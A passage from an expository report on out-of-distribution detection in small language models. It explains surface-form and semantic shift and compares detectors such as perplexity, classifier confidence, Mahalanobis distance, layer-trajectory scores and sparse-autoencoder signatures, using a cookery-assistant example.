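# Surface-form and semantic out-of-distribution detection in small language models

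## What does it mean for a text to be unfamiliar in form or in meaning?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from those a machine-learning system is meant to handle. A language model's inputs are texts, which can differ in form or in meaning. A text that is unfamiliar in form may contain strange characters or jumbled words, while one that is unfamiliar only in meaning may be written normally but cover a subject the system isn't meant to handle, or state something false. Many detectors use the internal vectors that a model computes as it processes a text. A recurring problem with small models is that these vectors change a lot when the form is odd but little when only the meaning is.

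Suppose a company builds an assistant for home cooks on a small language model that runs on a phone, and wants it to handle only questions about cooking. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, treat this kind of restriction as a gating problem, in which the system uses the assistant's scope to decide whether to let the assistant handle a request, reject it, or send it elsewhere. A detector can make this decision.

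### What happens inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors in turn. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vector of the current one. The word "stock" starts with the same vector in "simmer the stock" and "sell the stock", and the model can distinguish the two meanings only in later layers, after attention has added information from the verb. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last layer.

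Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There is no agreed cutoff between small and large models. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile app, sets it at about 3 billion parameters, yet counts Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion, among its examples. A survey by Lu and colleagues, which *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) cites, covers models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines a small model as one that can run on consumer, mobile or edge devices. Here, "small model" means one with up to about 4 billion parameters, close to the upper bound that *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) sets for "lightweight" models.

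### Reference set, score and threshold

A detector learns what is usual from a sample of normal inputs, called the reference set. This set can be small. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), which studies detectors on models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters, used 200 to 250 normal inputs per task. For the cookery assistant, the set might be a couple of hundred questions from real users. Inputs that resemble the reference set are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD).

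The detector gives every new input a score, and from here on a higher score means a more anomalous input. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

Researchers mostly evaluate the scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with a tie counting as half. If three ordinary recipe questions (ID) score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs score 3, 5 and 6, there are nine ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The OOD input scores higher in every pair except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

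Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to be scored as more normal than the normal ones. AUROC also does not determine which threshold the operator should use. In the example, a threshold of 4.5 catches two of the three OOD inputs with no false alarms, while a threshold of 2.5 catches all three but also flags the normal recipe question, which has a score of 4.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

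Shaheen and Mendelson recount that an OOD input used to mean one of a kind absent from the training data. That definition made sense for a classifier trained on a closed list of categories, but it makes much less sense for a model pretrained on a large part of the web.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics. Food and dining, which includes recipes, made up 3.6 percent of the corpus, and finance and business, which includes taxes, made up 7.5 percent. The finance category is broad, so these figures do not show that the web holds more tax advice than recipes. But a model pretrained on such text has processed a great deal of tax advice, so a tax question is not new to it. The question is out of place only because the company wanted a cookery assistant. If the same model served a tax helpline, with tax questions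 as the reference set, the question about boiling eggs would be the anomaly.

Saghir therefore defines OOD as different from the deployment reference, and explicitly not as absent from pretraining data. With an off-the-shelf model, nobody can be sure that typos, or most other inputs, are new to it. To obtain inputs that were new, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a character-level model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos, and then introduced typos, one per affected word.

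*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a model can look robust merely because a test resembles its pretraining data, and can still fail when goals or hidden assumptions change.

When a reference set is the standard for what is familiar, any feature its texts share, including length and spelling, can affect the result. Suppose a company's reference set contains two hundred cookery questions, all short and in tidy English because its own staff typed them. The detector isn't told which shared features matter, so it may score a long, misspelt question about soup as less familiar than a short, tidy question about tax.

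### Two kinds of shift

A surface-form shift is a change in the characters, formatting, vocabulary, style or length of a text. A semantic shift is a change in what the text is about or what it says. Papers on images and on safety often call surface-form shift "covariate shift", and papers on text classification often call it "background shift".

Those papers also define the two kinds more narrowly, in terms of labels. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) defines semantic shift as the appearance of new classes, and background shift as a change in features, such as source or writing style, that don't depend on the class. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives an example of each. When a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, the shift is semantic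 because the request belongs to a new class. When a classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative receives book reviews, the shift is background because replacing "movie" with "book" doesn't affect the label, even though most people would say the subject had changed.

The task thus determines which features of a text count as meaning. The subject of a review is background for a sentiment classifier, but it is the most important feature for an assistant limited to one subject. Published results on "background shift" therefore often mix changes of style with changes of subject, and applying them to the cookery assistant requires checking which of the two changed.

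Researchers also use "OOD" differently. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines OOD detection as identifying semantic shift alone. Under that definition, flagging an oddly formatted recipe question is a mistake, but under the broader definition it is a correct detection.

### Five levels of oddness

Form and meaning are a coarse division. With the cookery assistant it is possible to separate five levels at which something can be wrong:

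1. Characters and formatting: "h0w l0ng d0 i b0il an egg", or the same question buried in a block of web code.
2. Grammar: "egg long an boil how I do". Every word is ordinary, but they do not make a sentence.
3. Topic: "Can I deduct my home office from my income tax?"
4. Plausibility: "How long should I boil an egg in the freezer?" The sentence is sound and the words are kitchen words, but the situation it describes cannot occur.
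5. Truth or relevance of an answer: a user asks when roast chicken is safe to eat, and the reply is "when the thickest part reaches 47 °C". The correct figure is 74 °C.

Gibberish can be unfamiliar at the level of characters, as with random keystrokes, or only at the level of grammar, as with a shuffled sentence. Off-topic questions are unfamiliar at the level of topic. Misleading answers belong to the level of truth or relevance, although a clumsy one may also be implausible. An answer can mislead without being false. For example, "let the chicken rest for ten minutes before carving" is good advice but does not answer a question about safety.

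The levels differ in what a detector would need to pick up. A zero in place of an "o" is visible in the token itself, whereas bad grammar shows only in how neighbouring words fit together. Much of a text's topic is visible in its vocabulary, whatever the order of the words. Arora and colleagues measured roughly how much by training a simple classifier on word counts from both ID and OOD texts, which is more help than a real detector gets. It separated unfamiliar classes of Wikipedia articles from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.996, but managed only 0.72 on unfamiliar classes of news stories, so words do not always reveal the topic. On film reviews that people had edited as lightly as possible to reverse the verdict, it reached 0.775. Some trace of the change remained in the words, presumably because turning praise into blame usually means swapping a word like "great" for one like "dull".

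The false answer about chicken leaves no such trace. It has the same words, length and grammar as the true one, and even the same two digits. A detector could respond to the error only if the model had learned the fact about poultry that makes the answer false, and if that knowledge affected the hidden states. Neither is guaranteed in a small model.

The evidence does not show detection getting steadily harder across the five levels, from characters to truth. Baran and colleagues filled news headlines with random words from headlines of the same category, producing nonsense that no reader would take for news. Eight detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.68 on these headlines, which had familiar words but broken grammar. Six of the eight scored above 0.95 on text in foreign languages, where the words were unfamiliar.

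### Form and meaning can vary separately

The cookery assistant might receive any of these four inputs:

| | Usual meaning (cookery) | Unusual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual form** | How long should I boil an egg? | Can I deduct my home office from my income tax? |
| **Unusual form** | h0w_l0ng // sh0uld i B0IL >> an egg | xq7 vv%2 kkj] 0oop#w |

Random characters don't quite fit the last cell because they have no meaning; a tax question in garbled formatting would fit better. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, propose the same scheme for images, with semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes. Semantic attributes determine an image's category, while covariate attributes can vary freely without changing it.

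In real text the two axes are nearly independent, at least at the level of genre. Wettig and colleagues labelled each web page by topic and, separately, by format, meaning its style and purpose, such as tutorial, news article or product page. The overlap between topic and format was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means that topic gives no information about format and 1 means that it fully determines it. There are exceptions, such as technical documentation, which is mostly about software. A single event can also move a text along both axes; *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes this point about changes in how autonomous systems operate.

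The table also shows how a test can mislead. If a developer tests a detector only on plain recipe questions and random characters, the top left and bottom right cells, form and meaning change together. A detector that responded only to characters and one that responded only to subject would both get an AUROC of 1.0, so the developer could not tell which kind they had. Testing with the other two cells would distinguish them, because the character-based detector drops to about 0.5 on plain recipe questions and equally plain tax questions, while the subject-based one drops to about 0.5 on plain and garbled recipe questions. Wang and colleagues criticize the standard large image benchmarks for not adequately separating the two kinds of shift.

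### Why the difference matters to whoever relies on the alarm

The two kinds of shift require different responses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars in daylight. The system has no category for bicycles, so it should flag a bicycle as unknown. Cars are still a familiar category at night, but the system will probably recognise them less reliably. An alarm that did not distinguish the two cases would not show whether the problem was an unfamiliar object or poor light.

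A change in the form of a text is often harmless, but not always. Arora and colleagues found that a sentiment classifier trained on short excerpts from film reviews was 93.8 percent accurate on similar excerpts and 94.4 percent accurate on reviews of local businesses. Flagging the business reviews would have interrupted a system that was working well, and they suggest that adapting the model may be wiser than detection in such cases. However, a classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 12 percentage points less accurate when the sentences came from other genres.

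In the document-processing system that Baran and colleagues describe, flagged texts go to a human expert. If the detector responds to form, the expert will spend the day on typos and odd layouts. With the same fault, the cookery assistant would turn away people who type badly or write in a second language, but accept well-written tax questions. Missed detections are more serious, because a company that believes its detector checks meaning will take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the answer about chicken at 47 °C is fine.

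## How does a detector turn a model's internal activity into an anomaly score?

A detector can compute an anomaly score from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, the position of the model's hidden states relative to those of the reference set, or the way the hidden states change between layers.

These options require different access to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) sorts detectors into three groups. Black-box methods need only the model's outputs, white-box methods also need its weights, and open-box methods need training data or control over training. A company that downloads an open model has the weights but rarely the training data, though it can often use its reference set instead.

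### Token probabilities

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, with xₜ the token at position t, it is

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at each step. If a misspelling with a probability of 1/512 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 16. Computing perplexity requires one pass through the model and no labels, and the detector uses the reference set only to choose the threshold.

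Odd characters and scrambled grammar raise perplexity directly. An implausible or false statement can also raise it if the model has learned the relevant facts, but averaging over tokens dilutes the effect. If "47" is ten times less probable than the correct "74" in a 100-token answer about roast chicken, and all the other probabilities stay the same, the false answer's perplexity is only 2.3 percent higher. A change of topic is even harder to detect, because perplexity doesn't measure topic, and an off-the-shelf model may predict a plain tax question as well as a plain recipe question.

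Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on texts from one domain, offers a way to bring the topic in. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability that the original "base" model assigns to a whole text by the probability from its fine-tuned version:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

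A high value means that fine-tuning has lowered the text's probability, or raised it less than it raised that of normal texts. The score is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem which implies that the best possible score is the probability of x among OOD inputs divided by its probability among ID inputs. The fine-tuned model approximates the ID probability. Nobody knows the OOD probability in advance, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the base model's probability, using that model as an approximation of human language in general. They point out that using the fine-tuned model's probability alone would amount to assuming that OOD inputs are random strings, all equally likely.

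Some invented log-probabilities for three questions of equal length show what the division does:

| Input | Base model | Fine-tuned on cookery | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe question | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Misspelt recipe question | −70 | −60 | −10 |
| Plain tax question | −40 | −43 | +3 |

The misspelt question is the most anomalous by the base model's perplexity, and the other two tie. The tax question is the most anomalous by the ratio, because the misspellings lower both probabilities equally and cancel out. In practice the cancellation is less exact, but the ratio should still respond mainly to topic and to any style peculiar to the fine-tuning texts. The effect of a false statement will also tend to cancel out, unless fine-tuning has taught the model the relevant fact.

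The method needs two models and enough domain text for fine-tuning, but no labels. Short questions provide little evidence, so Zhang and colleagues also have the fine-tuned model generate an answer. They then compute the ratio for the question, the answer, the two together, or the answer given the question. The answer can help show that a question is outside the domain. For example, when they asked a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated the percentage of states that have one.

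### Classifier confidence

Suppose the company trains a classifier to sort cookery questions into baking, meat and vegetables. For each input the classifier computes one number per class, fᵢ, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a detector based on the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. The detector treats a low maximum as a sign of an anomalous input, so the anomaly score is the negative of this maximum. For example, a tax question that fits none of the classes might get probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

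It might also get 0.99 for baking. The exponential function turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 percent. They argue that the top probability is still useful for ranking inputs, because it tends to be even higher for inputs that the classifier gets right.

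Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 9 and 4 give a maximum probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 5 and 0, although the evidence for both classes is weaker in the second case. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

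With the temperature parameter in the full definition set to 1, the energies in the example are −9.01 and −5.01. The higher energy indicates the more anomalous input. Training a classifier tends to lower the energy of inputs like its training examples. Liu and colleagues compare a photograph from the classifier's own domain with an OOD image of a house number. The two images have nearly equal highest softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

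Both scores need a classifier trained on labeled data. They don't need the model's weights, and they need a reference set only to set the threshold. A chat model has no labeled classes, only a probability for each possible next token. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats perplexity as the counterpart of the maximum softmax probability for models that write text.

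Classifier confidence can drop when the topic is unfamiliar or when the text is so garbled that little evidence for any class remains. It indicates little about whether the text is plausible or true. For example, a classifier that sorts questions by ingredient can confidently and correctly label "How long should I boil an egg in the freezer?" as a question about eggs.

### Distance from the reference set

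To measure distance, a detector needs one vector per text. Ren and colleagues get this vector by averaging the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens. Doing this for every text in the reference set gives a cloud of vectors with mean μ. The detector then measures how far a new text's vector, z, is from μ.

Ordinary distance ignores the shape of the cloud. Normal texts may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, so the same displacement can be unremarkable or very strange. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account through the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the reference vectors vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together:

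D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For example, if the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, the formula becomes D² = x²/4 + y²/0.25. The squared distance is 4/4 = 1 for the point (2, 0) and 1/0.25 = 4 for the point (0, 1). The point (2, 0) is less anomalous, even though it is twice as far from the mean by ordinary distance, because it lies one standard deviation out in a direction where normal texts vary widely, while (0, 1) lies two standard deviations out in a direction where they vary little.

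Correlation matters in the same way. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.1 and 10. The second is larger because the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together in normal texts, while at (1, −1) one is above its mean and the other is below.

Ranking texts by this distance is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, to the reference vectors and ranking texts by how improbable it makes them. For vectors with d coordinates, the negative log of the Gaussian density is

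−log p(z) = ½ D²(z) + ½ log |Σ| + (d/2) log 2π

Only the first term depends on the text. In the uncorrelated example, |Σ| is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so its logarithm is zero, and the other constant is log 2π, or 1.84. The two points have negative log densities of 2.34 and 3.84, so they rank in the same order as they do by distance.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) brought the method to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They worked with image classifiers, so they could use class labels to compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They scored each image by its distance to the closest class mean. Without labels, a detector has to use a single mean. *Rainproof* (2022) identifies this as the method's main weakness in text generation, where hidden states form several clusters.

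A reference set of only a few hundred texts can also leave the covariance matrix without an inverse, because two hundred vectors can vary in at most 199 independent directions, while a hidden state may have a thousand coordinates or more. The usual remedies are to reduce the number of coordinates or to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. Saghir does both, with nine coordinates and a constant of 0.001.

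Several variants adjust what the distance is compared with:

- Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues adapted to text generation, subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad sample of web text. A typo that moves a vector away from both means should largely cancel, much as in the likelihood ratio.
- Mahalanobis++, by Müller and Hein, first scales every vector to the same length. According to *MahaVar* (2026), this makes the vectors fit the Gaussian assumption better.
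- CED-1C, Saghir's adaptation of an earlier method, compares a text with its three nearest reference texts, o. It also appends further reference texts, a, to both and measures how the distances change. The score is D²(x) − 0.7 × mean D²(o) + 0.2 × mean [D²(x + a) − D²(o + a)], where "+ a" means that a follows the text.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption after finding that the vectors in their image classifiers failed a statistical test for it. Their detector scales each vector to length 1, computes its ordinary distance to every reference vector, and uses the k-th smallest as the score. It needs no labels or matrix inverse. Ignoring the scaling, suppose the baking questions lie at −3 along some coordinate and the meat questions at +3. A text at 0 resembles neither group but has a Mahalanobis distance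 of zero, the lowest possible, while its distance to the nearest reference text is 3.

With k = 1, a single odd text in the reference set would make everything near it look normal. A larger k guards against that, but it has to suit the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 and k = 200 with 50,000 training images. In one test with 250 reference tweets, Saghir averaged the distances to the nearest ten.

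Anything that moves the hidden states can change these distances, so in principle they can respond to all five levels of oddness. How much they respond to each level depends on choices the designer makes before applying either formula.

### Which layer, and how to combine the tokens

The first choice is which layer to use. A detector that averages the starting vectors, before attention has changed them, uses little more than a list of words. If those vectors hold no information about position, "egg long an boil how I do" has the same average as "how long do I boil an egg", so no distance computed from that average can detect the broken grammar.

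In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a separate Gaussian at each layer of three 12-layer language models. A token's score largely followed how rare the token was in the lower layers, but this link weakened in the higher layers. The same formula can therefore measure mostly word frequency at one layer and something else at another. Lee and colleagues avoid choosing a single layer by using a weighted sum of the scores from all layers, but they learn the weights from labelled examples, which requires some abnormal inputs in advance.

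The designer also has to decide how to pool the tokens, which means turning many token vectors into one vector or one score. In most current language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. CED-1C uses only that state. Averaging over all tokens is more common, but it can erase the difference the detector is meant to find.

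*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial texts of two tokens, each token a vector with two coordinates. In every ID text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In every OOD text, one lies near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). No OOD token is near an ID token, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the averages, including Mahalanobis distance, can tell them apart.

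One remedy is to score each token before combining them. Li and colleagues compute a negative log density for every token and add up the results. Hofmann and colleagues' artificial texts show how much difference the order can make. They scatter the tokens around four centres with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ID tokens have a variance of about 2 along the diagonal that joins their two centres and 0.01 across it. An ID token then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1, and an OOD token one of about 200. However, a sum of token scores depends on the number of tokens, and length can badly distort a detector's results.

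AP-OOD instead changes how the average works. It starts by rewriting Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions wⱼ, with z̄ the average of a text's token vectors:

D²(z̄) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z̄ − wⱼ·μ)²

For each direction wⱼ, it then replaces the plain average with a weighted one, giving each token vector z a weight proportional to exp(β wⱼ·z). It computes the reference value the same way, over all the tokens in the reference set. When β = 0, every token counts equally, and if there are as many directions as coordinates, the formula is ordinary Mahalanobis distance again. When β is large, the tokens with the largest wⱼ·z get most of the weight.

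With the single direction w = (1, 1) and a large β, the token near (1, 1) in an ID text gets almost all the weight. Its product with w and the reference value are both about 2, so the squared distance is close to 0. In an OOD text, both tokens have a product with w of about 0, so the squared distance is about (0 − 2)² = 4. The new score therefore separates the two texts even though their averages are identical.

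The method can learn its directions from ID texts alone, but it can also use OOD examples when they are available. Hofmann and colleagues trained it on 100,000 ID texts, far more than the cookery company has.

Pooling matters most for subtler anomalies. In a fifty-token answer that contains one wrong number, a plain average reduces any change in that number's hidden state to a fiftieth of its size. An unusual topic affects many tokens, so averaging weakens its signal much less.

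### Changes from layer to layer

A trajectory score summarises how the hidden states change across all layers, so there is no need to choose a single layer. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such score, TV Score, for mathematical answers. Because these answers consist mostly of digits and a few symbols, answers to very different problems end up with similar hidden states. Their distance from the reference set at the last layer therefore provides little information, but the paths their hidden states take through the layers may still differ.

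TV Score averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each layer l and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, D²ₗ, from the reference answers at that layer. The score is the average change between neighbouring layers:

S = (1/L) Σₗ |D²ₗ − D²ₗ₋₁|

Here L is the number of layers. If the squared distance runs 3, 4, 3, 4, the average change from one layer to the next is 1. If it runs 3, 9, 2, 10, the average change is 7, which marks a more anomalous answer. A text whose squared distance from the reference is 20 at every layer scores zero, so a high score indicates that the distance varies between layers, not that it is large.

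Observations of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model above this report's size limit for small models, motivated the method. After the model was fine-tuned on simple arithmetic problems, its hidden states for all problems changed little from layer to layer until about layer 20. After that, the changes soon shrank for familiar problems but stayed large for unfamiliar ones. The method needs hidden states and reference texts but no labels. It was designed for answers, but Saghir adapted it to user inputs as Input-TV, which averages over input tokens and ignores correlations between coordinates.

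Saghir's own trajectory score, the trajectory radius, describes each text with nine numbers. Most of them rest on the cosine between a token's hidden states at neighbouring layers, which is 1 if the vector keeps its direction and lower the more it turns. The nine are:

- the average cosine over all pairs of neighbouring layers, the lowest cosine, and the cosine one sixth of the way up
- the amount of turning (one minus the cosine) in the last third of the layers, and its ratio to the amount in the first third
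- the slope across layers of the spread between a text's token vectors, and how much that spread varies
- the average cosine between the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network, the other main component of a layer
- the change in attention's share of the combined size of those two outputs, from the first third of the layers to the last.

The score is the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from their averages in the reference set. Computing it requires the model's internal activity and a reference set but no labels, although Saghir used labels to choose the nine features from 21 candidates. The nine numbers do not record what the hidden states encode. If the vectors for an egg question and a tax question turn by the same angles and match on the other measures, the two questions get the same score, so topic can affect the score only indirectly. An odd form or an implausible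 statement could affect it to the extent that the model processes such text differently.

It isn't always obvious which direction of change should count as anomalous. D²HScore, a method for checking generated answers, combines the spread of the token vectors around their mean with the largest shift between layers in the average of the most-attended tokens. Large values are meant to indicate a faithful answer, so Saghir's version for inputs, Input-D²H, reverses the sign. The designer has to choose the direction before the test, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Anyone who picks the better direction after seeing the test labels is measuring how separable the two groups are, not how well the detector works. This matters in practice because trajectory distance sometimes ranks anomalous texts as more normal than normal ones.

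Jelenić and colleagues examine the transformations between layers rather than the vectors. Their method, BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection), tests how sensitive each layer's output is to a tiny change in its input. They call a transformation smooth if it maps nearby hidden states to nearby outputs. They hypothesize that training produces smooth transformations from one level of abstraction to the next for inputs like the training data, and that these transformations suit other inputs poorly, especially in the upper layers, where features are more task-specific.

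The Jacobian matrix J contains the rate at which each output coordinate of a layer changes with each input coordinate. BLOOD's measure is the sum of the squares of all its entries:

φₗ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²

BLOOD computes φ, the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, for each transformation between layers. A high φ means the transformation is sharp, which indicates an anomalous input. If a layer passes two coordinates on unchanged, φ is 1 + 1 = 2. If it triples small changes in one of them, φ is 9 + 1 = 10. Computing a full Jacobian for vectors with hundreds of coordinates takes a lot of compute, so BLOOD estimates φ by averaging (wᵀJv)² over many draws of random vectors v and w. Jelenić and colleagues used 50 pairs of vectors per layer. One variant of the score averages φ over all layers, and the other uses only the last transformation.

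BLOOD uses the model's weights to compute derivatives, but itself requires no training data or labels. It does require a model whose training reflects the intended scope. Jelenić and colleagues applied it to models fine-tuned as text classifiers, and concluded that this training had mainly smoothed the transformations of ID inputs while leaving those of OOD inputs largely unchanged. An off-the-shelf model has not been fine-tuned on cookery, so BLOOD would have little basis for separating recipes from text about tax. With suitable fine-tuning, it could respond to differences in form and topic. It is less likely to respond to differences in truth, since a false sentence about chicken may pass through the layers as smoothly as a true one.

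### Signatures made of sparse features

The individual coordinates of a hidden state have no clear meaning, because a model packs many concepts into overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the hidden state and penalises using many features at once. People can often describe a feature in words, as a concept or a grammatical pattern.

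Shaheen and Mendelson build an anomaly score on such features in Gemma 2, using the version with 2 billion parameters and a larger one with 9 billion. Their SAEs have about 16,000 features at each layer. The method first reduces a text to a short signature:

1. At each layer, the SAE converts every token's hidden state into features, and the method averages each feature over the tokens.
2. It removes features that are active in a large share of all text, since they say little about the domain.
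3. It keeps the ten strongest features at each layer and discards their exact values, so that a feature is either on or off.

The score then depends on how the features at one layer lead to those at the next. From the reference set, the method counts C(i, j), the number of texts in which feature i is on at one layer and feature j at the next, and N(i), the total of these counts over all j. It converts the counts into probabilities:

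p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

D is the number of features, and the small constant α keeps pairs that never occurred from getting a probability of zero. For a new text, the method averages −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers, and then over the layers. A high score means the text has feature pairs that are rare or absent in the reference set.

Suppose a feature for boiling is on in 50 reference questions. Each question has ten features on at the next layer, so N(i) is 500. Ignoring α, if a feature for eggs is on at the next layer in 40 of those questions, the pair has a probability of 0.08 and contributes 2.5 to the average. A next-layer feature that is on in only one of them has a probability of 0.002 and contributes 6.2.

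The method requires hidden states, a reference set and SAEs trained for the model, but no labels or fine-tuning. An operator can look up which features caused an alarm, which is not possible with any distance between raw hidden states.

These signatures are well suited to detecting topic, because a text about tax activates tax-related features on many tokens. Shaheen and Mendelson also tried using only the last token, but found the averaged features more stable. Odd formatting can affect the signature if it activates its own features strongly enough to reach the top ten. Two subjects that activate the same SAE features have the same signature, so the detector can't distinguish them. A single wrong number is unlikely to affect the score, because any feature it activates must still rank among the ten strongest after averaging across tokens.

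## Does the kind of shift decide which detector works?

For text classifiers built on small models, the kind of shift usually decides which of two detectors scores higher. It is less useful for predicting how well the better detector works, which also depends on the size of the shift, the length of the texts and how the classifier was trained. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from RoBERTa, a model of about 110 million parameters that turns text into vectors but doesn't write replies.

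### Perplexity against classifier confidence

Arora and colleagues made the first systematic comparison for text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. One detector used the perplexity of GPT-2, a small text-generating model that they fine-tuned on ID texts. The other used the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size, trained on the same texts.

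They had a theoretical reason to expect different failures. Suppose a text x consists of semantic features s, which vary with the label y, and background features b, which don't. If s and b are independent, the probability of a label is

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

Because p(b | y) is the same for every label, the background term cancels, and background shift doesn't affect an ideal classifier's confidence. An ideal language model's perplexity depends on the probability of the text itself, p(x) = p(s) p(b), so both kinds of shift affect it. But when only s has changed, ordinary variation in b adds noise.

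A simulation with 200 numerical features, some semantic and the rest background, supported this. Moving the OOD points along the background features never improved detection by the confidence score, while changing the semantic features generally made confidence a better detector than density.

The results on 14 pairs of real datasets mostly followed the same pattern. Two pairs had semantic shift, with some classes held out of training. Confidence did better than perplexity on both, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.602 on unseen news categories and 0.888 against 0.754 on unseen classes of Wikipedia articles. The other twelve had background shift, either between collections of reviews or between collections of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Perplexity did better on eleven of these, with AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.989, and worse on one, with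 0.680 against 0.765 for confidence.

Arora and colleagues also split one sentence-pair collection by genre, which gave another 20 pairs. Perplexity outperformed confidence on all of them, and confidence stayed between 0.45 and 0.59. Perplexity detected telephone conversations as OOD most easily, scoring 0.83 to 0.93, presumably because transcribed speech differs so much from written prose. With articles from the magazine *Slate* as the reference, perplexity scored only about 0.61 on fiction and on government documents. A magazine covers many subjects in many styles, so little may look unusual compared with it.

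Some of confidence's low detection scores came on new texts that the classifier handled well. A classifier trained on short film-review excerpts was slightly more accurate on business reviews, and its confidence separated the two only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.575. When a sentence-pair classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 68 percent on new material, the AUROC was 0.787. Confidence is closer to a forecast of whether the classifier will be right than to a measure of how unfamiliar the text is, and some operators will find such a forecast more useful.

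Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so Arora and colleagues ran two controlled experiments in which they could vary the amount of each shift:

- For background shift, they took film-review excerpts and appended unrelated text, from Wikipedia for the ID inputs and from online comments for the OOD inputs. The additions ran from 25 to 200 words. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the additions grew, and confidence was much less sensitive to them.
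- For semantic shift, they started with the 40 most frequent categories of a news dataset as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. Confidence improved as more categories moved, and perplexity was less sensitive.

Appending text to both groups was a good design because it meant the OOD inputs were not simply the longer ones. However, Wikipedia articles and online comments differ in subject as well as style, so the experiment shows that perplexity responds to material irrelevant to the label, but not necessarily to form.

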